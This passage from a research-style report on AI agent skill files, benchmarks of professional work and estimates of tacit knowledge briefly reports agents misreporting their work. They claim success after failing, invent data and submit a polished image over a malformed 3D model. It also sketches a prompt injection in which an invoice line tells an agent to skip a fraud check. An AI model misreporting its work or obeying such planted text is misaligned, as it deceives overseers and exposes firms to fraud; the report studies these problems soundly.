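3. The program writes the first to a file called work.md and the second to persona.md, then combines them in a SKILL.md. It also makes a version of each half that an agent can load without the other.
4. The user corrects the result in ordinary language, for example with "he would not say that". The program archives the old version before changing anything, so the user can go back to it.

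A software engineer's work file might list what they check first when reviewing code, such as whether the program verifies who is making a request. It makes sense to keep this separate from instructions for imitating the engineer's tone, because a firm that wants the checklist has little use for the imitation.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the skills reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work, and they report no test of either. They suggest a good test, which is to check whether the skill catches the same problems in code as the engineer it came from. Until someone runs it, there are reasons to doubt the skills. Like a trained model, the program can use only what was recorded, so it would miss the clerk's phone calls. A chat log also shows what the colleague decided but not whether the decision was right.

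### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of human-written skills. In each of its 87 tasks, an agent receives files and an instruction, and a program checks the output. *SkillsBench* estimates that a specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four for another 28. Contributors supplied the skills, which had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task.

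Li and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without. They did this for 18 configurations, each of which paired a model with a harness, the software that connects it to files and tools. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Because a configuration that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, they also calculated a normalised gain:

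*g* = (*p*<sub>with</sub> − *p*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *p* is the pass rate. On average, skills closed 25.5 per cent of the distance to a perfect score.

The skills that helped most supplied a specific method or technical detail. Agents asked to create an Excel pivot table with code passed 1.9 per cent of the time without help and 40.7 per cent of the time with a skill that explained how. On a task about flood risk, a skill that named the statistical method American hydrologists use raised the pass rate from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent. On another task, a skill that explained where to find hedge funds' official filings and how to read them raised the pass rate from zero to 68.5 per cent.

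Gains varied a lot by field, as these five of the eight show:

| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate with skills | Pass rate without | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office and white-collar work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

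Li and colleagues think skills help most where the models' training data contained little about the procedure. That would explain the modest gain in office work, since the internet has plenty of advice about spreadsheets. But the office-work figure comes from only 14 tasks, and a different 14 could easily have given a different result.

Short skills did better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with compact instructions gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length instructions gained 21.5, against 14.5 for detailed instructions and only 0.7 for the longest. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. These comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest instructions, so they do not prove that shortening a long skill would improve it. They are consistent, though, with what happened on the 13 of 87 tasks where skills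 hurt performance. In those cases, the skill often prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, give an example from the same benchmark, a task about scheduling exams. Without skills, one configuration passed all three times, once by rough trial and error. With skills that recommended a more rigorous method, it ran out of time on all three attempts. Another model with the same skills abandoned that method when it got stuck, and passed. Across all 87 tasks, skills improved the overall results of all nine configurations tested, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. A firm that changes its model therefore can't assume that its old skills will still help.

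### Can the model write its own skills?

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could write good skills by thinking about the task first, which would remove the need to interview people. In each of three configurations, one session of the model wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills written by people had raised pass rates in the same configurations by 18 to 25 points.

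When Li and colleagues read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent in the second session had often never opened the skills. In other cases, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task, or the skill presented a wrong assumption as fact. One skill had the agent treat the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the calculated weight wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept answers based on millimetres too. Some of the loss therefore comes from the set-up and would shrink with better software, but a model that writes a skill from its own knowledge still adds no information that it did not already have.

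A model can write more useful skills when it can try the task and learn how it did. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model than any in Li and colleagues' tests, on 83 of the tasks. It passed 45.5 per cent without skills, 42.9 per cent with skills it had written in advance, and 56.4 per cent with skills written by people. Tao and colleagues then had an agent draft skills, test them, study the failures and revise, while a separate reviewer rejected changes that did nothing. With the resulting skills, the pass rate was 60.7 per cent, higher than with the human-written ones. As with AlphaZero, reliable feedback took the place of an expert.

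How much human skills help depends at least as much on the details of the set-up as on the generation of the model. GPT-5.5, with the same OpenAI harness, gained 19.7 points in Li and colleagues' tests but 11.9 in Cheng and colleagues'. GPT-6 Luna's gain of 10.9 points therefore does not show that newer models need human skills less.

Chalef and colleagues at the company Zep sell a service that writes skills from records of finished tasks. It uses an attempt only if someone or something other than the agent has confirmed the result, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. In their test, a strong model did each task first, and the service turned its successful runs into skills for three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, mostly because of gains on tasks the strong model had solved. Since the weaker models were repeating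 those same tasks, the main tests do not show whether the skills would help with new ones. Still, a firm with thousands of similar invoices may only want to repeat the same task more cheaply.

Skills can raise an agent's average score while making it fail tasks it would otherwise get right. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) tested machine-written skills on questions about US Treasury documents and on spreadsheet problems from an Excel forum. They compared results with and without skills on each task, using three models and three sets of skills for each model. The skills fixed 553 failures but caused 324 new ones, a net gain of about 5 percentage points. Only three of the 18 comparisons remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, all with the same model on the spreadsheet problems.

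Tank and Nama examined the 81 broken answers about Treasury documents. In 59 of them, the agent followed the skill's procedure but started from the wrong table, year or definition, which it had read correctly without the skill. In another 14, it never opened a skill, but the descriptions in its context window alone seem to have changed what it did. They conclude that skills contain too much about procedure and too little about reading the inputs and checking the output. The clerk could contribute something close to this missing guidance, since the five steps of the procedure were never the hard part of her job.

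Skills made from records also carry a security risk. A fraudster could put a line in an invoice telling the agent to skip the duplicate check. If a skill were later made from the agent's records, that instruction might end up in the firm's own procedure. Chalef and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that found 157 malicious ones.

### Finding the right skill

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already in the folder when the agent starts. Outside it, Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills in 2026, and somebody has to pick one. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, took 84 of the tasks and made the conditions more realistic a step at a time, with a collection of about 34,000 public skills. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, the pass rate fell at each step:

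| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the 20-point gain disappeared when the agent had to find the skills itself. When none had been written for the task, only 3 points were left, and two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills at all. One reason was that agents did not open skills that would have helped. Even when the folder held only the right skills, Claude loaded all of them in just 49 per cent of its attempts.

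An agent has more trouble choosing the right skill as a collection fills up with similar ones. In a test in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the first choice was right 70.5 per cent of the time among 5 similar skills and 53.4 per cent among 100. Among 100 randomly chosen skills it was right 84.1 per cent of the time, so similarity matters more than number. A firm that wrote a separate skill for each of its four hundred suppliers would create this problem, and would do better with one skill and a table of suppliers.

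A skill on the right subject may still leave out a necessary step. Cheng and colleagues took the 23 tasks that each had a single skill and replaced that skill with the most relevant one from public marketplaces. With their strongest configuration, the pass rate was 42.0 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent with the original skill and 36.2 per cent with none. For a task about medical test results, the top-ranked replacement could convert between units only if the agent already knew the starting units, and working those out was a large part of the task.

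Some of these losses look fixable. Liu and colleagues let the agent attempt the task first and then rewrite the skills it had found to fit that task. This raised Claude's score from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the collection contained the right skills. When it didn't, rewriting did not help Claude, presumably because there was nothing useful to rewrite. Training also helps. *Think with Skills* (2026) reports that a small open model's score on SkillsBench rose from 35 to 62 per cent after it was trained to plan with skills. It used the same expert-written skills in both tests.

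### Where the scores stop applying

SkillsBench shows that written expertise can help an agent a great deal, but its average gain is larger than a firm should expect, partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected any where skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

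The benchmark also leaves out work that is hard to codify. A program has to be able to mark each answer, which rules out a tactful letter to a supplier, and someone had to be able to write down the skill, which rules out a clerk's feeling about an odd invoice. The half of attempts that still failed shouldn't be read as the tacit part of the job, because every task came with a worked solution that somebody had written down and that passes all the checks.

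Some of the gain may also have come from having more text, whatever it said. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant text of the same length. Yang (2026) made that comparison in *Signal or Noise?*, a study of 31 public skills for web development, and recommends it as a minimum standard. Yang found that rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples, and that the skills did most harm on easy tasks. A skill for the clerk's job should probably focus on the haulier and leave out how to compare two numbers.

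The benchmark may understate how much skills can help a firm, because most of its skills explain public but obscure methods that a better model might already know. Even a better model won't know about the haulier unless someone tells it. There is less evidence on such private knowledge because companies rarely publish it. Bakal reports that Yahoo put its internal conventions for software engineering into 87 skills, and that 67 engineers who answered an anonymous survey estimated they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. But Bakal works at Yahoo, and people often misjudge how much time a tool has saved them. The building firm could run a better test by giving an agent last year's invoices, with and without the clerk's skill, and counting how many bad ones it stops.

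## How much of white-collar work can be written down?

A skill file can hold only what somebody has put into words, so a firm that wants to hand office work to agents would like to know how much of that work has been put into words. Management writers have said for decades that 70, 80 or 90 per cent of an organisation's knowledge is tacit.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

None of these figures seems to come from a measurement. The 90 per cent figure was circulating by 1999, and at least one academic article has since repeated it, supported only by a citation and the word "reportedly". In KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management*, a columnist repeats a figure of 95 per cent because it has "a ring of truth", while admitting to having "no idea" how anyone calculated it.

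People in document management had their own figure, which implied the opposite. In *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, Mancini (2010) admitted that he might have helped spread the claim that 90 per cent of corporate memory exists on paper. The claim came from a 1998 study by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, which seems to have collected executives' impressions. If "corporate memory" means the same as "what an organisation knows", the two 90 per cent figures can't both be right.

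Figures from the research firm Gartner may have added to the confusion. Joining Dots' *The Information Challenge* (2005) repeats Gartner's estimates that employees get 50 to 75 per cent of their relevant information directly from other people, and that more than 80 per cent of a company's digitised information is on individual hard drives and in personal files. Neither estimate measures tacit knowledge. People often ask a colleague for something that is also in a manual, and anything on a hard drive is already written down, even if nobody else can find it.

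A percentage also needs a unit, and knowledge has no obvious one. If the unit is invoices, most of the clerk's job is written down, because a newcomer with the five-step procedure would get most of the building firm's invoices right. If the unit is facts, nearly all of the job is in her head, because the procedure has only five steps and she knows the quirks of four hundred suppliers. If the unit is money, one fraud that she stops might be worth more than a year of routine approvals.

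### Rating tasks one at a time

Economists mostly avoid this problem by counting tasks instead of knowledge. They usually use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 900 occupations into some 19,000 short task statements. A researcher defines the property to measure, adds a few examples, and has a rater score each statement. The researcher then averages the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to the important tasks. The rater used to be a person but is now often a language model, because paying experts to make 19,000 judgements is expensive.

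Estimates of how much white-collar work can be written down depend heavily on how tacit knowledge is defined. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) labels subtasks that need "tacit judgment and expertise". The label covers knowledge that is hard to articulate, such as an experienced nurse's reading of a patient's silent distress, but also situations so new that past data are no guide, such as setting strategy in a crisis. These are two different obstacles to automation, because a manager could write down every reason for a crisis strategy.

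*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which analyses 750 million Chinese job advertisements, scores tasks for "routine codifiability" on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.54, and the middle 80 per cent of scores run from 0.30 to 0.80. Because 0.54 is an average rating, it does not mean that 54 per cent of work is codifiable.

Codifiability has a correlation of −0.35 with how much of a task language models can take on, while the need for creative originality has a correlation of 0.46. Physical work probably explains part of the negative correlation, since packing boxes may be very routine but a language model can't do it. Even so, codifiability looks like a poor guide to what current AI can do, which is consistent with models learning mostly from examples rather than rules.

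### An index of tacit knowledge

The most direct attempt to score tasks for tacit knowledge is an index from October 2025. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, wanted a measure that would not go out of date with each new model. He had three language models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) score the O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four properties, where 2 always means easiest to automate:

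- performance variance (PV), or how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task
- data abundance (DA), or how many digital examples of it exist
- tacit knowledge (TK), where 0 means that the task needs years of experience and 2 means that a beginner can do it from clear procedures
- the algorithmic efficiency gap (AG), or how little advantage the human brain has

No person rated any of the tasks. The score for an occupation is

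*E* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>(PV<sub>i</sub> + DA<sub>i</sub> + TK<sub>i</sub> + AG<sub>i</sub>) / (4 Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>),

where the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is 2 for a task that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation and 1 for any other. Because the four properties count equally, a task that only a senior professional can do may still score 1.5 out of 2, provided it gets full marks on the other three.

This helps to explain the results for office work. Management was among the most exposed job categories, along with science and technical work, while maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed. Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts were four of the five highest-scoring occupations. But when tacit knowledge was considered alone, better-paid occupations needed more of it. Schaal's rankings use only the combined score, so they don't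 show how much of an accountant's or a manager's work is tacit.

It isn't clear that the tacit scale measures tacit knowledge, either. Schaal defines it as judgement and skill that are hard to articulate, but then asks the model whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes "years of training and seniority". A tax adviser spends years learning rules that are all in print, yet the work would score as highly tacit. Beginners process invoices, so the clerk's work would probably score as needing almost no tacit knowledge, including the part she can't explain. The link with pay is also less informative than it seems, because senior people earn more whether or not anyone could write down what they know.

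The scores from o4-mini and Claude had a correlation of 0.81. Gemini's scores correlated less closely with the others, at 0.60 with o4-mini and 0.71 with Claude. Gemini successfully rated only about 60 per cent of the tasks. It also scored jobs with "technician" in the title, such as pharmacy, library and forest technicians, as much more exposed than the other two models did, apparently because of the word itself.

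### Exposure ratings and records of use

Schaal took his method from the best-known ratings in the field, which measure AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half without lowering the quality. They sorted tasks into three groups:

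- E0, where it would not
- E1, where the model alone would be enough
- E2, where somebody would first have to build extra software around the model

They then added these up in three ways. α counts only E1, β adds E2 at half weight, and ζ adds E2 in full. According to the human raters, α was 15 per cent of tasks, β 31 per cent and ζ 47 per cent. GPT-4, which rated the same tasks with a slightly different prompt, gave 14, 35 and 56 per cent. Newspapers and policy papers usually quote the results from β, under which about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with more than half exposed.

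The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had previously reviewed OpenAI's models. They mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. On α, they and GPT-4 gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but two raters who each picked 15 per cent of the tasks at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22. On β, they agreed only 66 per cent of the time, but the correlation was higher, at 0.59.

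None of this was meant to measure what can be written down. A model might halve the time it takes to draft a contract even though no one can state what makes a contract good. The lawyer would then use the remaining time to supply the missing judgement.

The Anthropic Economic Index starts from what people do with Claude. It also relies on a model for ratings, and gets many of its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its January release. But a transcript contains far more about a piece of work than a one-line task description.

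In March 2026 Anthropic combined these records with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if they automate it and half weight if they work on it together with Claude. Models could in theory speed up 90 per cent of tasks in office and administrative jobs and 94 per cent in computing and mathematics, but Claude covered 33 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematics. For data entry keyers, a single occupation, the figure was 67 per cent.

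The gap between what AI could do in theory and what people use it for doesn't show how much of the work is tacit. For example, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings count authorising drug refills as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had never seen anyone use Claude for it. The law, missing software or a need for human checks could each explain that. Anthropic's records also leave out any use of other companies' models.

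The latest release, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), adds a survey that asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Anthropic suggests that the more experienced group may have built up tacit or local expertise. That is plausible, but experienced people also spend more of their time managing others, which could also explain the gap. About half of the respondents were either managers or in computing and mathematical jobs, and all of them had chosen to use Claude, so the survey is weak evidence about invoice clerks.

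The June release also gives some reason to doubt that people must write work down before they can delegate it. In ordinary chats that produced a blog post or article, the typical user and Claude went back and forth 13 times, while the typical session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, contained a single human prompt. Users left many more of the choices to Claude when it produced websites and apps than when it produced translations. Nobody had specified those choices, although this doesn't show that the user would have made the same ones.

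*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring codification itself. It matches skill files shared on GitHub, a site for publishing code, with O\*NET tasks. A shared skill file is good evidence that somebody could write down at least part of a task. But firms have little reason to publish files about their own suppliers, so the lack of a shared file is only weak evidence that a task can't be written down.

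### An event planner's job, task by task

The table uses four tasks of an event planner to show how the measures disagree. The tacit scores for the first two tasks are examples from Schaal's instructions to the models. The other entries were assigned by hand using each measure's definitions, so they are illustrations and not figures from the datasets.

| Task | Tacit score | Exposure group | Would observed exposure count it? |
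|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect venues against the customer's requirements | 0 (needs long experience) | E0 | No |
| Coordinate hotels, transport and catering | 1 (needs some) | E2, with software to send and track requests | At half weight while planners use Claude for drafts, in full once they automate it |
| Choose suppliers to suit the customer | 0 or 1 | E1, for comparing quotes | Probably at half weight |
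| Check bills and approve payment | 2 (needs little) | E2, with access to the accounts | In full, if firms automate it |

All three measures treat venue inspection as hard to automate, but for different reasons. For Schaal, it is hard because customers leave much of what they want unsaid and venues try to hide their faults. Under Eloundou and colleagues' definition, it is hard because a language model can't walk round a hall. That would matter less if the planner carried a camera, but the difficulties Schaal describes would remain.

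The measures disagree most about choosing suppliers. A model can compare five caterers' quotes in a minute, which makes the task look highly exposed. An experienced planner may also know which caterer turned up late last summer and which one will accept a change in guest numbers on the day. Whether the model can halve the time without lowering quality depends on whether anyone has given it this information, and the rater can't tell that from the task statement.

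The measures agree that little stands in the way of automating one task, checking bills, which is also the whole job of the clerk at the building firm. But the words "check bills" leave out her knowledge of the haulier, her phone calls to the foreman and her feeling about an odd invoice.

### What the ratings miss

Eloundou and colleagues warned that a list of tasks may leave out skills that are "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", and that if tasks are not a valid description of how people work, most of their analysis fails. Their weighting of tasks also produced some odd results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that people who use the scores do not always pass on such warnings. They argue that a list can record the separate tasks in a job but not the judgement, trust and relationships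 that connect them.

Breaking jobs into smaller tasks may not solve this. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set of 26 skills that take an agent through a social science study, from the first idea to journal submission. Zhang rates research activities separately for codifiability and for tacit knowledge, and argues that every stage includes some work to delegate and some to keep. In the literature review, for instance, an agent can check each reference against several databases in a fixed order, but a sense of which questions matter comes from years in the field. This is one researcher's framework and isn't based on measurement, but it fits the clerk's job quite well, since each of her five steps is partly written down.

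Another worry is that ratings made by language models may only repeat what people commonly say about jobs. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) defends such ratings, arguing that models have been trained on enough text about occupations to stand in for a panel of experts. Its scores correlate at 0.85 with the closest existing measure, different models put tasks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.75), and rewording the prompt makes little difference.

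But their training text includes the common opinion that nurses have intuition and data clerks don't. Models trained on much the same text could give similar ratings that are all wrong. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.72 between Schaal's index and Eloundou and colleagues' is weaker support than he thinks, since both rate the same task list and depend at least partly on language models. A better check would compare a model's rating of a task with what happens when somebody tries to write the task down, and nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

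The size of the ratings is even less reliable than their order. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues (2026), who applied Eloundou and colleagues' rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The rank correlation could still be high, as it was, because two models could both rate bookkeeping as more exposed than plumbing even if one rated bookkeeping at 20 per cent and the other at 72. These differences in size matter little for comparing occupations, but they prevent a reliable estimate of how much office work can be written down.

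Better tools change the answer too. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters assessed the same tasks at the same time and found 15 per cent exposed to a language model alone, but 47 per cent once they allowed for software built around it. What counts as codifiable shifts similarly, since an agent's help may make the suppliers' quirks worth recording. Schaal tried to avoid this problem by telling the models to consider what a task fundamentally requires and ignore current limits. That works for some properties, but how much of a task is tacit depends on what people have managed to write about it so far.

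### Recording how people work

Researchers can record people at work instead of rating descriptions of the work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience. Three freelancers did each of the 16 tasks, which included checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks. Software recorded every click and keystroke, along with images of the screen.

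The recordings were very different from written procedures. Freelancers produced an average of 5,831 actions per task, which the researchers reduced to 981 by merging actions such as repeated key presses. They then used a language model to group the actions into steps and name the purpose of each step. A model that checked the results rated 84 per cent of the people's steps as clearly distinct from neighbouring steps, compared with 98 per cent of the agents'. Noise in the recordings may explain some of the difference. People's work may also divide less neatly into steps than a task list implies.

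The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, which the freelancers mostly did by eye in ordinary software. The agents finished at least 88 per cent faster and cost over 90 per cent less, but their work was worse. Some made up data, and some fetched a different file when they couldn't read the one they had been given. These were 2025 systems, so the gap in quality has probably narrowed. Still, a full description of how the freelancers worked would have been of limited use to the agents, because they worked differently. It would have been more useful to tell them clearly what a good result looks like and what they must never do to get one.

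According to the paper, its five kinds of skill affect 71.9 per cent of the daily tasks in 287 occupations that use computers. This figure measures how widely the skills occur, not the share of work that agents can do or that anyone can write down.

A firm could get a more useful number by auditing its own documents. The building firm might have the clerk and an analyst go through 200 recent invoices and mark whether the written procedure settled each decision. Where it didn't, they would note whether she could give a reason that someone else could apply. This would show what percentage of the decisions the procedure settled, and what percentage of the rest she could explain. The results would hold only for that procedure at that firm, and a sample of 200 would probably contain no fraud. Companies may well do this privately, but nobody seems to have published such an audit for a range of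 ordinary office processes.

### The range that the evidence supports

There is no credible single percentage for how much white-collar work can be written down. Exposure ratings estimate the share of tasks that AI could affect, not the share that can be written down. They range from about 15 per cent of all American tasks, with a 2023 language model alone, to a theoretical 90 per cent of office and administrative tasks.

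The closest measurements of how much experts have put into words come from medicine. They range from a little over 30 per cent, for surgeons' accounts from memory, to almost 80 per cent, for the fullest published list of steps for the neck catheter. The figure for an office procedure could fall anywhere between these two, or outside them. Neither figure includes what experts still couldn't explain after careful questioning. There is no estimate of how much knowledge of that kind exists, so there is no basis for saying that it makes up 10 per cent of a firm's knowledge or 90 per cent.

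## Can AI agents do jobs that depend on judgement built up over years?

Researchers can test an agent on a job without first working out how much of the job is written down. What they learn depends on how much context they give the agent. They could give it one invoice, along with the purchase order, the delivery record and a note that the haulier bills twice, and ask whether the firm should pay. Or they could give it the clerk's login and leave it to discover the double billing itself. Agents have improved very fast at tasks that come with the necessary context. There is less evidence about whole jobs, where the worker must already know the context or find it, and the results are more mixed.

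### Three tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment, based on their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the model's work at least as good. The ratings are fairly subjective, since two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

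*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects came mostly from freelancers on the Upwork platform and had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

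*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. Each project left behind emails, chats and an average of 166 files. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks. For each task, the agent has to find the relevant files, and it passes only if it meets every item in the expert's marking scheme. As a check, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task.

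The best scores have risen on all three tests. The February figures are from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The newest are from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and, for the Remote Labor Index, from Scale Labs, which helped develop the index.

| Test | Best score at launch | February 2026 | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% | 88.3% (November 2026) |
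| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (autumn 2025) | 4% | 21.3% (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% | 84.2% (November 2026) |

Some of this rise has little to do with better models. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, clarified the benchmark's tasks in September, which raised scores. It also ran the newest GDPval tests itself, so the 88.3 per cent score may not be comparable with the earlier figures. On Mercor's extended version, with 132 new tasks, the same model scored 75.8 per cent. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or on similar material, which Mercor sells.

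Results on the Remote Labor Index are harder to dismiss, because its test projects are private and people judge every result. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model. Both had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work, but Fable 5 had a larger budget.

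That index still has the lowest scores, and missing local knowledge can't be the reason, since the brief and files contain everything the agent needs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorted the failures of the first agents and found poor quality in 45.6 per cent and incomplete work in 35.7 per cent. In one of the less obvious failures, from the July tests, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, almost three times the score from human evaluators. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. Mostly, the agents lacked the skill of a good animator or draughtsman, which also takes people years to build but which they can take from one client to the next.

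### What these tests leave out

None of the three tests lets an agent talk to the client or a colleague. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks also leave out a company's general policies and strategy, which an employee has to keep in mind.

GDPval's instructions include nearly all the context. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. These exclusions remove much of what sets the clerk apart from a newcomer. They also tested instructions cut to 42 per cent of their original length, which left out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, mostly because it struggled to work out the context.

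The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires dealing with clients or whose results take time to judge. This is still somewhat realistic, because freelancers often start with a brief and a folder of files. APEX-Agents has the most realistic clutter, but the answer is always somewhere in the files. A clerk checking whether a delivery arrived may not find the answer in any file.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on these tests would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. That seems right for the jobs these tests sample, though a firm may need fewer people to delegate and check the work than it once needed to do it.

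### Finding out how a particular firm does things

The September revision of APEX-Agents added firms' own conventions to the test. If a valuation could use either the mean or the median, an email or an old spreadsheet now shows which one the firm prefers. The instructions tell the agent that such guidance exists but not where to find it. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93.1 per cent of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15 per cent. Yet Kimi K3 gained more from searching than any other model did.

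Agents were also inconsistent. A model might make sense of a messy email thread on one attempt and not open the mailbox on the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading models, and it passed 56.3 per cent of the tasks on all four attempts, which is low for work such as invoicing, where firms expect a clerk to get the same task right every time.

Sometimes no document states the fact the agent needs. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated an imaginary financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. One question asks what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record lists none, but on one call the salesperson promises five percentage points off for every month in which the customer has reported an urgent problem, up to fifteen. To reach the correct answer of 15 per cent,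 the agent has to find that promise and then count the months in a different system.

When they could run code, the four strongest models correctly answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions that came with all the rules, either in the question itself or in a document. Each agent also tried eight questions with a hidden fact, three times each. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right in 6 at most. Two questions required choosing between similar records, such as three renewal offers, only one of which the customer had signed. All the agents together answered those two correctly in one of 84 attempts.

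Gruenbaum and colleagues always made the obvious record misleading, so the test probably overstates how often office records mislead. It also covers only eight questions about one invented company. Still, the salesperson who made the promise could have remembered it without searching thousands of calls. And all the evidence in this test was on record, unlike the site foreman's opinion of a delivery.

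Requests from a real workplace might be a fairer test. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, started from 5,291 tasks that staff at an AI start-up had given to an agent in spring 2026. They kept 852, after removing those that nobody could reproduce or that did not make sense by themselves. On 120 hand-checked tasks from this set, the best combination of model and software scored 0.663 out of 1. Marketing and finance tasks were among the hardest, and Zhong and colleagues think one reason is that they depended on the company's own conventions. The models are now several months old, but the filtering is a bigger limitation. A request such as "do it the way we did for the last client" tests a worker's experience, but may well have been removed because it makes no sense by itself.

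In software engineering, AI agents seem to be better at writing code that works than at knowing what the people who maintain the software would accept. That second ability is close to what Collins calls collective knowledge. Opus 5.5 solves 98.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a program works. FrontierCode also tests whether maintainers would accept the change, given its scope and their conventions, and Mercor lists the same model first on it with 54.6 per cent. On Senior SWE-bench, which Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* describes as a test of senior-level correctness and taste, the best models reach 34.7 per cent. The tasks differ, so the gap in scores does not measure taste alone.

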